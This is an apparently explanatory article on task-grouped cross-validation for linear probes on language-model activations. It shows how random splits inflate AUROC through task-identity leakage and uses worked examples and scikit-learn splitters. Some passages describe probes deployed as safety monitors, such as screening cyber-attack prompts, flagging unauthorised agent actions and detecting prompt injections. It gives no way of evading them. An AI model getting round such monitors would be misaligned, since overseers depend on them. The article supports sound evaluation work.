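# Task-grouped cross-validation for probes of model internals, and how much random splits overstate accuracy

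## Probes, cross-validation and why the task matters

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from the internal activations of a trained neural network. The label might be whether the answer a language model is about to give is wrong, or whether its attempt at a programming task will fail. Task-grouped cross-validation estimates how accurate a probe will be by keeping all the data from each task together, in either the training set or the test set. It is more common to split the data at random. When the data contain several attempts at each task, random splits usually overstate the accuracy to expect on new tasks, because the probe can score well by recognising tasks from its training data.

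Here, a task is one problem, question or assignment given to a model. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, with its own activations and label. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) calls a run a trace, meaning the reasoning that the model generates in one attempt at a problem. Papers on software agents tend to call it a trajectory.

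### Hidden states and the probes fitted to them

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token position. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what a model represents before it picks an answer, records 62 hidden states at the last token of the prompt in Google's Gemma 4 31B. Each hidden state has 5,376 numbers, so one token position yields 333,312, and a prompt may have thousands of positions.

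Anyone who builds a probe therefore has to choose which layer and tokens to use. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) uses the hidden state from the last layer at the last prompt token before an agent writes a tool call (a request to an outside program). Other designs average hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt, or treat the hidden state at every token of a reasoning chain as a separate example, so that a single run supplies many examples.

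The idea of a linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points of a network. The comparison is apt in one respect that still matters: fitting the probe leaves the network unchanged. For a label with two values the usual choice is a logistic probe. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant, and it computes

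score = w · h + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b the constant, and p the predicted probability that the label is positive. In failure prediction "positive" means that the run failed. Fitting consists of finding the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, a sum over the training runs in which a positive run contributes −log p and a negative run −log(1 − p). A failed run to which the probe assigns p = 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum; at p = 0.1 the same run adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. Many authors also add a penalty on large weights, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, which means that the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

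A probe can, however, fit its training data too well. A logistic probe on one hidden state of Gemma 4 31B has 5,377 parameters, while according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled examples are enough to train a linear probe. With more parameters than examples, a linear classifier can in general reproduce any labels on its training data, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that the measurements of an overfitted probe would mean nothing. A probe's accuracy on the runs used to train it is therefore uninformative, and evaluating the probe depends on how it is tested on other runs.

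### From laboratory instrument to monitor

Researchers first used probes to find out what information each layer of a network holds. Probes now also have operational uses because, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), they need little extra computation, since they reuse activations the model computes anyway.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that screen prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyber-attacks. The monitor turns the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer near the middle of the model into a single score, in the simplest version by averaging w · h over the tokens. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can start a countermeasure instead of continuing the reply. A second language model could also do the screening, but might double the cost of serving the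 request. Kramár and colleagues also test a combined system, which relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low and uses a language model for the scores in between. Google has since used their findings in developing probes for publicly available versions of Gemini. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 for its own agents also uses activation probes, as its initial screening layer.

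If a company overestimates the accuracy of a probe whose scores it acts on, it may set the threshold in the wrong place or trust the probe with decisions that it should have left to a more expensive check.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Researchers often measure a probe's success by its accuracy or its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of runs the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold on its score. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive run scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every positive run scores higher than every negative run, and 0.5 is chance level.

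Four runs are enough to see how the measures differ. Suppose that runs A and B failed while C and D succeeded, and that a failure probe gives them these scores:

| Run | Outcome | Probe's failure score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 |
| B | failed | 0.4 |
| C | succeeded | 0.6 |
| D | succeeded | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies A and D correctly and B and C incorrectly, so its accuracy is 2/4 = 0.5. To compute AUROC, we compare each failed run with each successful one, which makes four pairs. A (0.9) scores higher than both C (0.6) and D (0.2), while B (0.4) scores higher than D but lower than C. The failed run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would classify B correctly and raise accuracy to 0.75, but AUROC would not change because the order of the runs would be the same.

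AUROC is also the safer measure when one outcome is much more common than the other. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analyses one collection of coding runs in which 83.3% failed. A rule that declares every run a failure would have an accuracy of 0.833 there, but an AUROC of only 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

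### Cross-validation in k folds

The plainest way to test a probe on fresh runs is to set some runs aside before training. Labelled runs are often scarce, though, and with a small test set much depends on which runs happen to be in it. Cross-validation gets round this by letting every run serve in the test set once. With five folds (k = 5) the procedure, as scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, the guide to a widely used machine-learning library, sets it out, goes like this:

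1. Divide the runs into five parts of about equal size, the folds.
2. Fit a probe on the runs in folds 2 to 5.
3. Use that probe to score the runs in fold 1, which had no part in fitting it.
4. Repeat with fold 2 as the test fold, then with folds 3, 4 and 5, fitting a new probe from scratch each time.
5. Compute the measure of interest on each test fold and average the five values.

Every run gets one out-of-fold prediction, which is its score from a probe that was not trained on its fold. Some authors compute a single AUROC over all these predictions instead of averaging the AUROCs from each fold. The two methods can give different results, and scikit-learn's documentation advises against using the single AUROC to measure generalisation because it mixes the outputs of several distinct models.

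Cross-validation assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed. The scikit-learn guide describes this as assuming that all samples stem from the same generative process, and that the process has no memory of the samples it has already generated. For a probe, this would mean that, given how runs behave in general, the particular runs in the training folds provide no further information about the run under test. The assumption fails when the data come in groups. In the guide's example, a hospital takes several samples from each patient. Two samples from one patient resemble each other more than samples from two different patients do, so each patient is a group.

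Many researchers use stratified folds, in which each fold has about the same share of positive runs as the whole dataset. This keeps a rare outcome from going missing in some fold, but it ignores which group a run belongs to. Runs from the same group can therefore still appear in both the training and test data, as they can in any random split.

### How data for probes break the assumption

Probe datasets contain many groups of related examples, most clearly repeated attempts at the same task. Two of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use for their hidden-state analyses each contain 5,000 runs, with one model making ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. The ten runs of a task start from the same assignment, so if the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the initial prompt, before the model has written anything, the ten vectors are identical except for small numerical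 differences in the hardware's computation. A random split then puts near-copies of a test input in the training set. Outcomes also tend to be similar within a task. In the paper's example of two tasks from the Django web framework, the agent succeeded in nine of ten attempts at one task and only one of ten at the other.

Groups also arise when researchers make several versions of one base problem. In the study of tool errors, an agent carries out each task under more than one condition, and each attempt yields several records, each from a different step. The evaluation's 1,027 training records, drawn from three models, come from at most 96 tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which deals with activation monitors for agents, uses broader groups than single tasks on one of its web benchmarks. It groups the data by intent template, a request pattern with blanks that can be filled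 in to produce several tasks.

Templates can make examples nearly identical even when none is repeated. A grammar test might contain both "the key is" and "the keys are", and a probe trained on either learns something about the noun as well as about number. For this sort of material, *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models develop during pretraining, groups its folds by lemma (the dictionary form of a word) or by matched pair. The paper states that the folds for another of its probes, which predicts how frequent the next token is, ignore document boundaries, so positions from one block of 2,048 tokens can be in both training and test folds. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so positions within a single run are no more independent than runs of a single task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* divides its data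 by question because the states of one reasoning chain are strongly correlated.

### The same twelve runs, divided twice

The table shows how the choice of split changes the folds in a small example with three tasks, four runs per task, and three folds of four runs. Each number is the fold a run is assigned to.

| Task | Random split: runs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Task-grouped split: runs 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
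| A | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| B | 2, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Let fold 1 be the test fold. Under the random split, it holds two runs of task A, one of B and one of C. The eight training runs are the other two runs of A, three of B and three of C, so every test run shares its task with at least two training runs. Under the task-grouped split, fold 1 holds all four runs of task B, and the probe again trains on eight runs, all from A and C.

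With more runs per task, overlap becomes almost certain. If each task has ten runs and each run is assigned to one of five folds at random, then on average about seven of the nine other runs of the same task as a test run are in the training set, and the chance that none are is roughly one in two million. If every task has a single run and no two tasks are variants of each other, there is nothing to group, so the two kinds of split are equivalent.

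### Two questions about future accuracy

Each split estimates something that a user might want to know, so neither is wrong in itself. One user may want to know how the probe will do on new runs of tasks that already have labelled runs. A company that runs its coding agent on the same 500 test problems every night, and keeps the results, is in this position. The probe can then legitimately gain accuracy by recognising the problem, because tomorrow's problems are the same as today's. Even here, the random split's estimate applies only to a particular amount of labelled data. With five folds and ten runs per task, it estimates how the probe does when it has about seven earlier labelled runs of the task to learn from, and a user who has only one or two should expect different accuracy.

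Another user may ask how the probe will do on tasks that were absent from its training data. Nearly everyone who runs a monitor on live traffic is in this position, because people keep bringing new requests. Answering the question calls for a task-grouped split. Kramár and colleagues use training, validation and test sets with no prompts in common. Subhnil and colleagues likewise keep each problem in either the training or the validation set, and report a split by trace for comparison.

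Which of these questions makes sense sometimes depends on the label. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) fits probes to a model that processes speech, and for most targets it puts different speakers in the training and test folds. It cannot do this when the target is the speaker's identity, because a probe cannot name a speaker who is missing from its training data. For that target, the paper uses ordinary stratified folds and describes the result as a measure of how well the probe tells known speakers apart, with no claim about unseen ones.

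Anyone who wants to stop failing runs early also needs to know whether the probe can distinguish runs of the same task that will fail from those that will succeed. A probe might do well on new tasks just by judging how hard they are. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore separate predictions that help decide where to allocate computing time from predictions that help decide whether to stop a run already under way.

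## How to build folds grouped by task

Putting whole tasks into folds takes a few lines of code. It is harder to keep information about the test tasks from reaching the probe through other choices the evaluator bases on the data, such as how to scale the hidden states or which layer to use.

### The procedure

1. Give every run a task identifier, the same for all runs of a task and different for different tasks.
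2. Place whole tasks in k folds, with the labels as evenly balanced across folds as possible. Save the assignment and use it for every probe in the comparison.
3. Take one fold as the test fold, and check that none of its tasks occurs in the training folds.
4. Divide the training tasks again, into inner folds of whole tasks. For each candidate layer and penalty strength, fit the scaling, any feature selection and the probe on all inner folds but one, and measure AUROC on the remaining one. Keep the setting with the best average.
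5. With that setting, refit the scaling, the selection and the probe on all the training tasks, and score the test fold once.
6. Repeat with every other fold as the test fold, and check that each run has exactly one out-of-fold prediction.

In pseudocode, steps 3 to 6 look like this:

```
for each fold k:
    test  = runs whose task is in fold k
    train = all other runs
    assert no task occurs in both train and test

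    inner = divide the tasks of train into folds
    for each setting (layer, penalty):
        for each inner fold j:
            fit scaler, selection and probe on train without fold j
            value[setting, j] = AUROC on fold j
    best = setting with the highest mean value

    fit scaler, selection and probe on train, using best
    score[test] = scores of that probe for test
    auroc[k] = AUROC of score[test]

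assert every run has exactly one score
```

The task identifier has to be unique across the whole dataset. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* takes its tasks from four suites of a benchmark for tool-using agents. Each suite numbers its tasks separately, so the authors group records by both suite and task number. All records of a task go into the same fold, whichever step or attack condition they come from. The 96 groups are split into five folds of 20, 19, 19, 19 and 19 groups, and the same folds are used for all three models.

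Storing fold assignments by run identifier is safer than storing them by row number. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, uses graphs of what each step relied on to predict whether agent runs will fail, which raises the same questions about folds as using hidden states does. Two versions of Zhao's collection of web-browsing runs shared 599 of their 600 runs. Replacing the other run shifted the order of the rows, so the two lists of labels disagreed at 241 positions until the runs were matched by identity. Zhao also confirmed that no grouped fold shared a task with its training data. That check catches coding errors but misses a task listed under two different identifiers.

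### Learning only from the training tasks

scikit-learn's user guide advises learning any preprocessing from the training set and then applying it to the held-out data. The library's Pipeline object does this automatically in each fold. For standardisation, which subtracts the mean of each number in the hidden state and divides by its standard deviation, the precaution usually makes little difference, because the calculation uses no labels. Feature selection is another matter. Suppose the 5,376 numbers in a hidden state were independent noise, and an evaluator kept those that correlated best with the labels of 100 runs. The best of them would reach a correlation of nearly 0.4 by chance. If some of the 100 runs later served as test runs, the probe would seem to predict their labels, and grouping the folds would not help because the selection came before the split.

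Choosing the best layer can have a similar effect. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* compares 49 layers on identical folds, so differences between layers cannot come from differences between splits. But if all 49 were equally good and their estimates varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest estimate would on average be about 0.045 above the true value. The real excess is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. The paper maps where information sits in the model, and it also reports the range of layers that reach at least 95% of the peak score, which guards against reading too much into a single peak. Users of a monitor want one figure for one probe, so it is better to choose the layer in an inner loop, without looking at the test fold.

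Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) use such a nested design in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*. They train a classifier to detect faults in transformer training from measurements such as gradient norms and attention statistics. Five outer folds hold out whole model-task pairs, and inner grouped folds are used to choose the settings. They fit the preprocessing inside the inner training folds and use the same outer folds for every method they compare. They repeated each training run with several random seeds and averaged the repetitions into one example before splitting, which also keeps near-copies from ending up on both sides of a split.

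If the inner folds were random, the final score would still be fair, since the probe would have seen none of the outer test tasks. But the inner comparison would favour settings that help a probe recognise tasks, such as a weak penalty, so the evaluator would probably end up with a worse probe for new tasks. This mistake is easy to make because scikit-learn's cross-validation function uses KFold or StratifiedKFold when the user specifies only the number of folds, and both ignore groups.

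Nested selection takes many more fits. With 49 layers to choose from, as in the audio study, five penalty strengths and four inner folds, each outer fold requires 49 × 5 × 4 + 1 = 981 fits, and five outer folds require 4,905. Linear probes train quickly enough for this to be practical, but with few tasks the inner comparisons may be too noisy to be useful. The alternative is to fix the settings beforehand. The tool-error study always uses the last layer and one penalty strength, so it needs no inner loop.

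If the selected layer differs between outer folds, the estimate applies to the whole procedure of selecting a layer and fitting a probe. To get a probe for use, the evaluator repeats the selection on all the tasks.

Even with grouped folds, tasks with many records can dominate the fit. The tool-error study therefore weights the training records so that tasks count more evenly, and it also weights the two classes. These weights change what the probe learns but don't prevent leakage, so grouped folds are still needed.

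### Choosing the unit

The right grouping unit depends on what future runs will share with the training data. If they will involve new tasks from the same repositories, the evaluator should group by task. If the repositories will also be new, grouping by repository is better.

| Unit kept together | What the estimate describes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Run | New runs of known tasks, where each run supplies many examples | The probe can still recognise the task |
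| Task | New tasks, possibly from known templates or repositories | Near-copies may have different identifiers |
| Template | New kinds of request | Fewer groups |
| Duplicate cluster | New tasks without close copies in the training data | Chains of similar items can form very large groups |
| Repository | New codebases | Very few groups, often with lopsided outcomes |

These units can overlap. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluates a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, two kinds of text meant to make a language model misbehave, on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. It treats the detector as a black box, so only its method of building folds carries over to probes. The paper puts two samples in the same group if they are pieces of the same original prompt or near-duplicates. It cuts each text into overlapping five-character strings and counts two texts as near-duplicates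 when at least about 80% of their combined distinct strings appear in both.

Examples connected by a chain of links then go in the same group. If A and B are pieces of one prompt, and B is a near-duplicate of C, all three form one group even if A and C have little in common. A group that holds a third of the data cannot fit into one of five equal folds, so it helps to check the size of the largest group before assigning groups to folds.

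Grouping runs by model and task together produces narrower groups than grouping by either alone. Jahan and colleagues group this way, and one of their two model families has 20 model-task pairs, from four models and five tasks. When they hold out one model's runs on a task, the other models' runs on that task can remain in the training data. Their design therefore estimates accuracy on new combinations of model and task, which is an easier problem than predicting on new tasks. Grouping by task alone would have left five groups for this family but only four for the other, which is too few for five folds.

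### How scikit-learn assigns groups

The library's three main grouped splitters each take a list with one group identifier per example and never put a group on both sides of a split. They differ in how they distribute the groups.

According to the scikit-learn user guide, GroupKFold without shuffling is meant to put the same number of examples in each fold, and with shuffling the same number of groups, regardless of their size. The *GroupKFold* reference page instead associates equal numbers of examples with shuffling. This discrepancy is harmless when every task has ten runs, but when some tasks have two runs and others fifty, evaluators should check the actual fold sizes.

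StratifiedGroupKFold also balances the labels across folds. It starts with the groups whose labels are most lopsided, typically large groups in which nearly every example has the same label, and places each group in the test fold that keeps the label distribution most even across folds. It never revisits a placement, so it can miss a perfectly balanced division even when one exists. The user guide recommends GroupKFold when the groups have similar label distributions.

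The folds may be only roughly balanced by class. The example on scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* reference page divides 17 data points, six of them positive, into three test folds while keeping each of eight groups together. The folds contain three positives out of six, two out of six and one out of five, or 50%, 33% and 20%. Balancing only fold size could give a much worse result, because the same eight groups can form folds of six, six and five with all six positives in one fold. A probe tested on that fold would have had no positives to learn from.

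Shuffling in StratifiedGroupKFold only exchanges groups with about the same label distribution. Changing the random seed may therefore alter the folds less than a user expects, and results may look stable across repeated splits simply because the folds are similar.

LeaveOneGroupOut makes each group a separate fold. With 500 tasks, this means training 500 probes, each on 499 tasks. This makes the most of scarce training data, but each test fold contains runs from only one task, so AUROC is undefined for a fold if all its runs had the same outcome.

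For a single train/test split, GroupShuffleSplit holds out a random selection of groups. The better-known train_test_split can balance labels but has no option to keep groups together.

### Why the balance of labels matters

A comparison between random and grouped folds should change only the grouping. Goehausen and Sousa used the gap between the two to measure leakage, but an earlier version of their evaluation compared label-balanced random folds with plain GroupKFold, which does not balance labels. Uneven labels were likely because some of their 16 benchmarks contain only attacks and others only harmless prompts. The gap therefore reflected both leakage and label imbalance, and they came to regard it as only a loose upper bound on leakage. They switched to StratifiedGroupKFold to balance the labels in both sets of folds.

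They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of positives that raise an alarm). F1 depends on how common positives are in the test fold. If half the prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless prompts has a precision and an F1 of 0.9. If only a tenth are attacks, the same detector's precision falls to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.64.

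AUROC does not depend on the share of positives in this way, but imbalance still affects it through training. When one fold holds most of the failed runs, the probe tested on that fold has few failures to learn from. This happens easily with grouped folds, because all of a task's runs must go in the same fold.

Balancing folds also has a drawback. The user guide describes stratification as a workaround for engineering problems, such as measures that are undefined when a class is missing, and warns that it can make results look artificially similar across folds. The spread between stratified folds is therefore a poor guide to uncertainty. Jahan and colleagues omit the standard deviation over folds for a different reason: it would mostly reflect which pairs each fold happened to hold out.

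### When grouping breaks down

A collection can have many runs but few useful tasks. One of Zhao's collections holds 600 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, but they cover only 35 tasks, and only five of those tasks have any successful runs. For AUROC to be defined in all five folds, each fold needs exactly one of these five tasks. Randomly assigning seven tasks to each fold would achieve this about 5% of the time. Stratification can produce this arrangement, but every success in a test fold would still come from one task, and the probe would have been trained on successes from only four others. Zhao's result for this collection does change under grouping, but five tasks are very few to base a conclusion on.

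Another collection, SWE-Gym, could not be split into five usable folds by repository. Only two of its 11 repositories contain a failed run, so at least three of any five test folds contain only successes, and AUROC cannot be computed on them. Using two folds, with one of those repositories in each, would make AUROC computable, but each probe would be trained on failures from a single repository. Zhao reports no AUROC for this grouping and bases no claim on it.

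A shortage of tasks can also affect only part of an evaluation. The tool-error study trains a separate probe for each step of a task, and later steps occur in fewer tasks. When a fold's training data for a step covers fewer than three tasks or only one class of outcome, the study instead uses a probe trained on all steps together. This happened for 384 of 4,147 predictions: 195 for one version of Qwen, 161 for GLM and 28 for the larger Qwen. For the larger Qwen under one kind of attack, leaving out the fallback predictions changed AUROC only from 0.431 to 0.428. The study highlights this comparison because its probe did worst there, but the larger Qwen had the fewest fallbacks, so the result is weak evidence about the other two models.

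Grouping by task changes little or nothing when few or no tasks have more than one run. Each task in SWE-Gym has only one run, so random folds already hold out whole tasks. In Zhao's OpenHands collection, 26 of 574 tasks have two runs and the rest have one. If random and grouped estimates agree on data like these, that does not show that the probe is free of task-identity leakage, because few or no tasks could appear in both the training and test folds. Goehausen and Sousa make the same point about their own diagnostic, which is uninformative when no two samples share a prompt or closely resemble each other.

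When the label is itself the group, as in speaker identification, grouped cross-validation cannot estimate accuracy. The audio study could still group folds by speaker when predicting recorded gender or dialect region. Each speaker has only one gender label, so under random folds a probe could identify the speaker and predict the label it saw for that speaker in training. A probe that predicts which programming language a task uses has the same problem. All runs of a task share that label, so grouped folds are necessary, and other tasks have the same label, so they are possible.

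### Averaging over folds or pooling the scores

The procedure produces one AUROC per fold and one out-of-fold prediction per run. Averaging the AUROCs compares only runs scored by the same probe, while pooling the predictions into a single AUROC also compares runs scored by different probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are two folds and the hidden states contain no information about failure. The best a logistic probe can do is to give every run in one fold the failure rate of the other fold, which it was trained on.

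| Test fold | Failed runs | Successful runs | Score given to every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |

Within each fold all scores are tied, so both AUROCs and their average are 0.5. Pooling the folds creates 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run. The failed run scores higher in 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, lower in 8 × 8 = 64, and ties in the remaining 32, which each count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (4 + 16)/100 = 0.20. A probe with no predictive information appears to rank runs backwards because holding out many failures lowers the failure rate in the training data.

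Folds with equal failure rates would remove this effect, which is another reason to stratify. Weighting the two classes equally in training would also remove it, because both probes would then output 0.5. The tool-error study uses such weights, so its pooled results should be less affected.

Scores from different folds can still differ in scale for other reasons, because the probes learn from different tasks and, with nested selection, may use different layers. If one probe gives its failed run 0.9 and its successful run 0.7, while another gives 0.5 and 0.3, each ranks its own fold perfectly. The pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the second probe's failed run scores below the first probe's successful run. Goehausen and Sousa's results are weak evidence of such a difference in scale. Their best threshold varied from 0.200 to 0.650 over five folds, but F1 stayed between 98.48% and 98.68%,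 and a detector that separates the classes so well has many thresholds that work almost equally well.

Averaging also has drawbacks. It fails if a fold has only one class, it gives small folds as much weight as large ones, and it ignores every comparison between runs in different folds. Ignoring those comparisons hardly matters with five folds of a hundred tasks each, since each fold still contains a wide range of tasks. With LeaveOneGroupOut, each fold holds only one task, so the average measures how well the probe separates failed from successful attempts at the same task, but not how well it separates hard tasks from easy ones.

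The average over a few large, stratified and grouped folds is therefore the safer main figure for estimating performance on new tasks. It is also closer to actual use, in which a single probe scores all the runs. The pooled predictions are still convenient for calculating confidence intervals over tasks, and Zhao uses them this way while averaging over folds for the main results. If the pooled and fold-averaged results differ much, comparing each fold's mean score with its failure rate will often reveal the cause. Converting the scores to ranks within each fold would put them on a common scale but also erase any real difference between a fold of mostly hard tasks and a fold of mostly easy ones.

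## Why a random split overstates accuracy

A random split overstates a probe's accuracy on new tasks when each task has several runs, the activations reveal which task a run belongs to, and runs fail more often on some tasks than on others. The probe can then learn each training task's usual outcome and predict that outcome for the same task's runs in the test set. This problem, called task-identity leakage, can occur even when the code has no errors and no test run appears in the training data.

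Leakage requires all three of these conditions. If each task had only one run, no task could be on both sides of the split. If hidden states from the same task were no more alike than those from different tasks, a probe could not use them to identify the task. If every task failed equally often, identifying the task would not help predict the outcome. Repeated agent runs usually meet all three conditions, as they do for the two Django tasks described earlier.

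A probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels is not enough to cause leakage. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, ran five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 hidden states per layer from each of three models, with half randomly labelled 0 and the other half 1. Each model's mean accuracy across layers was between 0.478 and 0.486, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Each example had its own random label, so one example's label held no information about another's.

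### How a linear probe can memorise tasks

A weighted sum may seem too simple to memorise hundreds of tasks, but hidden states have so many dimensions that it can. Take the average hidden state h_t of each of T tasks. To give each task a chosen score s_t, a linear probe has to satisfy

w · h_t + b = s_t for every task t.

These are T linear equations in d + 1 unknowns: d weights and the constant b. Suppose T is at most d + 1 and the averages are in general position, meaning none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. The equations then have a solution for any scores, so a linear classifier can give the tasks any labelling. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three points in all eight possible ways, provided the points do not lie on one line. No straight line can separate the four corners of a square when each diagonal pair shares a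 label and the two pairs have different labels.

A probe on one layer of Gemma 4 31B has 5,376 dimensions, so it could fit any labelling of up to 5,377 tasks. The coding collections described earlier have only 500 tasks, and the study of tool errors has only 96 task groups. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trains probes with 2,560 dimensions on only 600 prompts. Even above the limit, a probe can still memorise many labellings. A linear classifier in d dimensions can produce half of all possible labellings of 2(d + 1) tasks in general position.

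The probe trains on single runs, which scatter around their task's average, and it has to score runs it has not seen. The fitted weights show why it can still do this. If the fitting procedure adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the cross-entropy, the best weights satisfy

w = (1/λ) Σ (y_i − p_i) h_i,

where the sum goes over the training runs, y_i is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and p_i is the probability of failure that the probe assigns to run i. The score of a new run with hidden state h is therefore

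score = b + (1/λ) Σ (y_i − p_i)(h_i · h).

Each failed training run raises the score and each successful one lowers it, in proportion to the dot product h_i · h, which tends to be large when two hidden states are alike. A run's siblings, the other runs of the same task, usually have the hidden states most like its own, so their outcomes have the most influence on its score. In the extreme case where hidden states from different tasks have a dot product of zero, only the siblings affect the score. If b is also zero, the score is positive exactly when most of the siblings in the training set failed, so the probe takes a majority vote among them.

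Probes for grammar can have this problem too, because they can memorise words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb by memorising the word, without using anything the model represents about its grammatical role. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed testing for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and measuring how well a probe learns the labels. A probe can learn them only by memorising words. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes relied less on memorisation than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

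Results on other kinds of data also suggest that leakage inflates the scores of simple classifiers less. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran six classifiers on up to 2,047 tabular datasets and put copies of test rows into the training data. At a duplication rate of 10%, the average rise in AUROC was 0.44 times its standard deviation across datasets for logistic regression and 1.11 times for decision trees. But the typical dataset had only 18 columns, enough for a linear classifier to fit arbitrary labels to 19 points. Logistic regression on thousands of dimensions can memorise far more points, so Roth's result is weak evidence that leakage would affect probes as little.

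### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose there are 100 tasks with ten runs each. Half of the tasks are easy, with each run succeeding with probability 0.9, and half are hard, with each run succeeding with probability 0.1. Each task has its own hidden state, a random vector that is the same in all its runs and unrelated to the task's difficulty. The activations therefore identify the task but contain no other information.

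With five random folds, a test run has on average 7.2 of the nine other runs of its task in the training set. Most of these runs succeed if the task is easy and fail if it is hard, and the chance that the majority has the opposite outcome is under half a percent. The probe therefore predicts success for nearly all runs of easy tasks and failure for nearly all runs of hard ones, and it is right about 90% of the time.

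The AUROC is also about 0.90. Nine-tenths of the failed runs come from hard tasks and nine-tenths of the successful runs from easy ones, which gives four kinds of pairs:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Share of pairs | Chance that the failed run scores higher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 0.81 | about 1 | 0.81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
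| Easy task | Easy task | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 0.01 | about 0 | 0 |

With task-grouped folds, the training data don't include the fingerprint of any test task, and the fingerprints of other tasks don't help the probe classify it. If each fold holds ten easy and ten hard tasks, accuracy and AUROC are both 0.50 on average. With only 100 tasks, a single dataset could easily give an accuracy anywhere from 0.42 to 0.58. The random split's optimism is 0.40, all of it due to leakage.

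Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, simulated a similar situation in medical diagnosis, with people in place of tasks. They generated 10 to 20 records for each of 20 people, labelled 13 of the people as ill, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). In one simulation, the illness had no effect on the measurements, but each person's successive records resembled each other. A random split of the records gave an AUROC of 0.80, while a split by person gave 0.57, which is compatible with chance for so few people. In another simulation, each person's measurements varied around a personal average unrelated to illness, and the random split gave 0.89.

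They also reassigned the diagnoses among people at random, gave all of each person's records the new label, and retrained the classifier. This removes any real connection between measurements and illness, so an AUROC above 0.5 under a random split has to come from recognising people. In the first simulation, the median AUROC after reassignment was 0.77, nearly as high as with the original labels. The same test can be run on a probe by exchanging whole sets of outcomes between tasks with the same number of runs. The worked example would still give about 0.90 after such an exchange.

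A high score on the exchanged outcomes shows that the probe can recognise tasks, but not how much this inflated the original estimate. Recognition adds less to the score when the probe also has a good real signal. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues added a strong effect of illness to their first simulation, the random split gave 0.97 and the split by person 0.95, although the classifier could still recognise people. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) fits probes to positions within long sequences, where neighbouring positions closely resemble each other. The median share of variance explained was 0.986 under a random split and 0.976 on held-out sequences. The inflation may therefore be small even when related examples fall on both sides of a split, so it needs to be measured.

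### Fewer runs, or tasks that are more alike

The worked example is extreme in having ten runs per task and tasks that are either very easy or very hard. The general case needs two quantities. Let q be the probability of each task's more common outcome, so that q was 0.9 above. Let c be the probability that the probe predicts that more common outcome. Accuracy is then

qc + (1 − q)(1 − c) = 0.5 + (2q − 1)(c − 0.5).

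The factor 2q − 1 measures how much the tasks differ, and c − 0.5 measures how well a task's kind can be inferred from the siblings. The table gives the fingerprint probe's accuracy under five random folds, assuming it predicts the majority label among the siblings in the training set and guesses if there are none or they are tied. With task-grouped folds, every entry would be 0.50.

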